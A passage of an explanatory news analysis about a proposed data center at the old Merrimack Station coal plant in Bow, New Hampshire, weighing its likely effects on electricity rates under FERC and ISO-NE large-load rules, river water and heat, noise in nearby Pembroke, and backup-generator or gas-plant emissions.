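A data center may also need new lines and substations. A utility can easily bill one customer for a line that only that customer uses, but the cost of upgrading the shared network is harder to assign because other customers use it too. If the data center later closed or used less power than it had promised, those customers could be left paying for the upgrade for decades. Utilities also earn a return on what they build. Eversource has asked federal regulators for a return of 11.39% on new transmission investments, according to a June column in the Concord Monitor by Donald Kreis, the state's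 consumer advocate.

### How it could lower them

Much of a grid's cost is fixed, so if lines already have room for another customer, that customer's payments reduce what everyone else owes. *In the Dark*, a study of Mississippi by Synapse Energy Economics, acknowledges this benefit but warns that data centers may still raise other customers' rates. *The Rise in Data Centers and Energy Bills* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, also argues that data centers can lower household rates in some circumstances.

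In New England the saving would probably be small. If the region needed no new lines and customers paid for transmission in proportion to their demand at the summer peak, a 350-megawatt data center would cover about 1.4% of transmission costs. That would reduce everyone else's total wholesale costs by about 0.4%. A 0.75% rise in energy prices, or about 50 cents on a price of $68 per megawatt-hour, would cancel the saving.

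The benefit could grow as the region spends more on its grid. Power Advisory cites an ISO-NE study that found the region needs $16 billion to $26 billion of transmission investment over 25 years. But new demand would also add to the large amount the region already has to build. In *Transmission*, presented at a symposium in Maine, Pfeifenberger (2026) said that electrification and data centers together will double the generation New England needs.

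A data center is more likely to lower bills if it adds enough new electricity to the grid to offset its own use. Solar panels on the Merrimack Station land could supply only a little of that. Solar farms typically need five to ten acres per megawatt, so even 400 acres of panels would produce less than 4% of what a 350-megawatt data center could use in a year.

### Who pays, now and under the proposed rules

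Eversource says a developer has to pay the costs of its connection, but federal regulators are less sure that the current rules protect everyone else. In June 2026, FERC ordered ISO-NE to justify its rules for large loads or propose changes. Akin Gump's *FERC Launches Section 206 Proceeding Targeting ISO-NE’s Treatment of Large Loads* (2026) lists the gaps that FERC identified, including the lack of a standard agreement making large customers bear the costs and risks of network upgrades. FERC preliminarily found that the rules are unfair without such provisions, according to Runge and Czepiel's *FERC Show Cause Order* (2026).

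ISO-NE filed its answer on November 13, less than three weeks before the Bow hearing. Headwaters Wire's *ISO New England files FERC proposal for large loads like data centers* (2026) reports that the proposal covers customers that draw at least 50 megawatts at one site from high-voltage lines. The Bow project would qualify at either 200 or 350 megawatts.

| Cost | Who pays under the current rules | ISO-NE's plan for large customers |
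| --- | --- | --- |
| A line or substation for the data center alone | The developer, according to Eversource | Aims to keep costs from shifting to others |
| Upgrades to the shared network | Others may be exposed, in FERC's preliminary view | No guaranteed service until the upgrades are finished |
| Higher energy prices | Everyone who buys at the market price | Customers without guaranteed service cut back when local prices pass $250 per MWh |
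| More capacity | Customers across the region | Large customers bring their own, and ISO-NE buys none for them |

A data center could choose "firm" service, which the grid guarantees, or a cheaper commitment that would let ISO-NE make it use less power. It could also take interim service for at least seven years while waiting for upgrades.

The $250 threshold would do more for reliability than for ordinary bills. New England's prices exceed it in only about 1% of hours, or about 88 hours a year. The rest of the time, the data center could keep drawing power and pushing up prices. The typical price is about $68, so it could more than triple before the data center had to cut back.

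The requirement for new supply may also be weaker than it sounds. In July ISO-NE wrote of making large customers bring their own new "generation". By November its *Large Loads Integration Key Project* used the phrase "bring your own new capacity". Capacity is the ability to provide power when the grid is short. A battery can count as capacity, but it has to charge from another source and would not offset 3 million megawatt-hours of use. ISO-NE plans to file the details in 2027, which may settle whether the change in wording matters.

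FERC could also reject the plan. In October it turned down most of a similar proposal from PJM, which runs the grid in much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest. That proposal would have cut power to large customers that lacked matching new generation. FERC found that it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). ISO-NE has acknowledged that its own ideas raise questions about state authority.

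If FERC approves the plan, applications would open on June 1, 2027, and each would require a $50,000 fee and a $150,000 deposit. Studies would normally take 90 days, much shorter than a one-year pause in Bow.

Bow can do little about electricity prices, because its planning board has no power over wholesale markets or utility rates. The Democrats' planned state bill for data centers of 30 megawatts or more could help with the cost of infrastructure but could not easily reverse a rise in market prices. Stronger protection would come from a long contract with minimum payments, which the owner would owe even if the data center closed, and from new generation that runs during the same hours as the computers. Granite Shore has not said whether it would offer either.

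### What the governor and the consumer advocate said

Ayotte based her opposition partly on a conversation with the head of ISO-NE. According to WSHU, she said he had confirmed that a large data center would raise prices in New Hampshire and across New England. According to the Concord Monitor, she said he had confirmed that "this is not sustainable" in terms of energy costs. The second claim is much stronger, since a price increase could be small.

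ISO-NE's documents support the weaker claim. The July report calls data centers "a generational disruption" and warns that they could arrive faster than anyone can build power plants for them. But it describes healthy reserves of generation, a largely uncongested transmission network, and markets flexible enough to meet the challenge. It also proposes conditions for connecting data centers, so ISO-NE apparently thinks the region can sustain some.

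ISO-NE wrote in a letter that data centers had not been a driving factor in New England's wholesale electricity costs because the region had so few. Acadia Center's *Data Center Interest, Opposition on the Rise in New England* reports that last winter was the most expensive in the history of the region's wholesale markets. Those high prices had other causes, but they are a reason to worry about adding demand.

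Eversource's chief executive, Joe Nolan, told investment analysts in May that he didn't want data centers in the region. "It's only going to drive up the price of energy," he said. His view deserves some weight because Eversource could profit from building power lines for data centers. He was also promoting 2,600 megawatts of new supply that he expected to moderate prices. Even if all that supply ran at full power, the Bow project would use more than an eighth of it.

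Kreis suspects another motive. His June column argued that Eversource likes to dominate its customers, and that data centers would be large enough to challenge it. He imagined their owners working with households and the Community Power Coalition of New Hampshire, which has nearly 200,000 customers, to reduce demand and the need for new lines. Eversource would then have less to earn a return on.

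Kreis called a data center complex in Maryland "an obscene insertion" into the countryside and dreaded something similar in New Hampshire. But he wondered whether responsible development could make electricity more affordable. In *Rates and Rights* (2026), published in the Concord Monitor on September 10 after the Bow news, he urged readers not to panic about the project.

Kreis represents household customers, so he has no obvious reason to play down a threat to their bills. But the alliance he hopes for is speculative. A data center's owner might bargain only for itself, and it would want more grid capacity if the existing lines were too small.

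### Water and heat

Computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. At full power, a 350-megawatt data center would have to get rid of about 350 megawatts of heat, and the cooling method would largely determine the data center's effect on the Merrimack River. The table gives rough estimates based on the physics of warming and evaporating water.

| Cooling method | How it works | Water per MW each day | Total at 350 MW |
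| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Once-through | Pumps take in river water and return it warmer | About 1 million gallons, if the water warms by 10°F | About 340 million gallons, nearly all returned |
| Evaporative | Towers evaporate water to carry heat away | About 9,400 gallons lost | About 3.3 million gallons lost |
| Dry | Fans blow outside air over sealed pipes | Almost none after filling | Almost none |

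A 200-megawatt project would need a little over half as much. Evaporative towers also discard some water to keep minerals from building up, so they would take in more water than they evaporate. In a New Hampshire winter, outside air could provide much of the cooling without evaporation.

The coal plant used once-through cooling, which returned most of the water to the river. At full power, its pumps could take in nearly 290 million gallons a day, almost 90 times what a 350-megawatt data center would evaporate. The evaporated water would not return to the river, but a data center with cooling towers would need far smaller intakes, which would trap fewer fish and draw in fewer eggs.

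At full power, Merrimack Station probably released about twice as much heat into its cooling water as a 350-megawatt data center would have to remove, because a coal plant turns only about a third of its fuel's energy into electricity and much of the rest warms the cooling water. But the plant was mostly idle in its last years, and a data center running all year could give off at least five times as much heat annually as the plant sent to the river in those years. Cooling towers or dry cooling would release most of that heat into the air, while once-through cooling would send nearly all of it to the river, where warmer water holds less oxygen for fish.

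Jane Frink would have much less reason to worry about the water reaching Hooksett if the data center used dry cooling with no discharge, though rain could still wash spilled diesel or other pollutants into the river. The effect of evaporative towers would be harder to judge because they discard water containing concentrated minerals and often treatment chemicals.

A data center that discharged cooling water into the river would need a federal permit. Granite Shore already has one for the coal plant, but its limits suit a coal plant. EPA's *Joint Extension of Public Notice* (2024), for example, covers a change regulators proposed that year to the rules for water that carries ash. The notice invited "all persons" to comment and allowed anyone to request a hearing, so Frink could probably do the same for a new discharge permit.

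The source of the water matters too. A reporter told Columbia Journalism Review that Google's data centers use about 40% of the city's water in The Dalles, Oregon, and that the city would not provide forecasts of the company's future use. If the Bow project relied on wells and evaporated 3.3 million gallons a day, it would need to pump at 11 times the rate that a consultant once called unsustainable at the Nottingham site. The river could supply that amount far more easily.

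The planning board could ask for dry cooling or a daily limit on water use that tightens during droughts. It could also require the owner to publish its meter readings. Even a chief executive who argued against blanket bans in Fortune (2026) wrote that developers should be open about their water use and pay for the substations and transmission they need.

Lyn Lull feared for wildlife as well as the river. No one can estimate those risks without a site plan, because building on the old plant's paved ground would disturb much less habitat than building in nearby woods.

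### Noise

The coal plant was quiet for most of its final years, but a data center's cooling fans would run day and night. Beth Hamilton-Karas lives just over a mile away in Pembroke, which is a long way for the sound to travel.

Sound from a small source drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. If one cooling unit produced 70 decibels at 50 feet, it would produce about 30 decibels at a mile, roughly the level of a quiet rural night. But 200 identical units would be 23 decibels louder than one, or about 53 decibels at a mile. That is a little quieter than normal conversation and would be easy to hear at night.

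This estimate ignores trees, buildings, hills and the sound that air absorbs, so the real level would probably be lower. But low-frequency hum fades less than other sound, and cool air above a river can bend noise back toward the ground. People in homes directly across the water could hear much more than Hamilton-Karas would.

Large, slow fans and sound walls would help with noise, as would placing the equipment on the side of the building away from the river. Dry cooling saves water but usually needs more fans, so a design that reassured Frink about water could bother Hamilton-Karas with its noise. Bow should therefore look at water and noise together.

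The noise limit in the original version of SB 439 would not have helped much in Pembroke, because it applied only within 300 feet of a residential district. Its 5% cap was also unclear. Five percent of 40 decibels is 2 decibels, which people can barely notice, but a 5% increase in sound energy is only about 0.2 decibels, which is too little to enforce. Bow could avoid both problems by setting a nighttime limit in decibels at named locations, including the Pembroke riverbank, and a separate limit on low-frequency sound.

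To judge whether a noise limit was realistic, the board would need the number, type and positions of the cooling units, and measurements of the area's current noise level.

### Air pollution

Jobel told the Concord Monitor that he looked forward to a skyline without smoke because "these guys are not going to use coal". He is almost certainly right about coal, but a data center could still have exhaust stacks.

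A 350-megawatt project would need more than 100 backup generators to cover its full load if each produced 3 megawatts. If they burned diesel, their exhaust would contain fine particles and nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs. Testing each generator for half an hour a month would total only six hours a year, but testing many at once on a still day could send a noticeable amount of exhaust across the river.

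ISO-NE's proposal could make the generators run much longer. If the data center switched entirely from grid power to diesel whenever local prices passed $250, it would run the generators about 88 hours a year and burn roughly 2 million gallons of fuel. The proposal is meant to protect electricity customers, but Bow and Pembroke would then have more pollution. The owner could avoid this by computing less during those hours or by using batteries.

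An air permit could limit how many hours the generators run and require filters and catalysts, which remove much of the pollution. Bow could ask the owner to test one generator at a time on weekdays and to rely on batteries for short outages.

A gas plant on the site, which Granite Shore has not publicly proposed, would be a much bigger change because it could run all year. The state's exemption for off-grid power would apply only if the project gave up its grid connection. Under ISO-NE's proposal, a data center that stayed connected could not subtract its own generation from the demand that the grid operator counts.

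Large off-grid projects are under way elsewhere. *Keep Data Centers On The Grid* (Pomerantz, 2026) describes Amazon's plan for a 7.6-gigawatt gas-powered data center in West Texas, which could become the largest single source of carbon pollution in the country. Pomerantz would rather let data centers connect to the grid on terms that benefit other customers.

An efficient gas plant that supplied 350 megawatts all year would emit about 1.2 million metric tons of carbon dioxide. The coal plant probably emitted no more than about a third of that in a year when it ran less than 10% of the time. The gas plant would release far less sulfur and mercury per megawatt-hour than the coal plant, but it would produce nitrogen oxides near people's homes.

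Connecting to the grid would move most of that pollution away from Bow but might not reduce it. Gas plants elsewhere in New England would probably generate much of the extra electricity, with similar carbon emissions.
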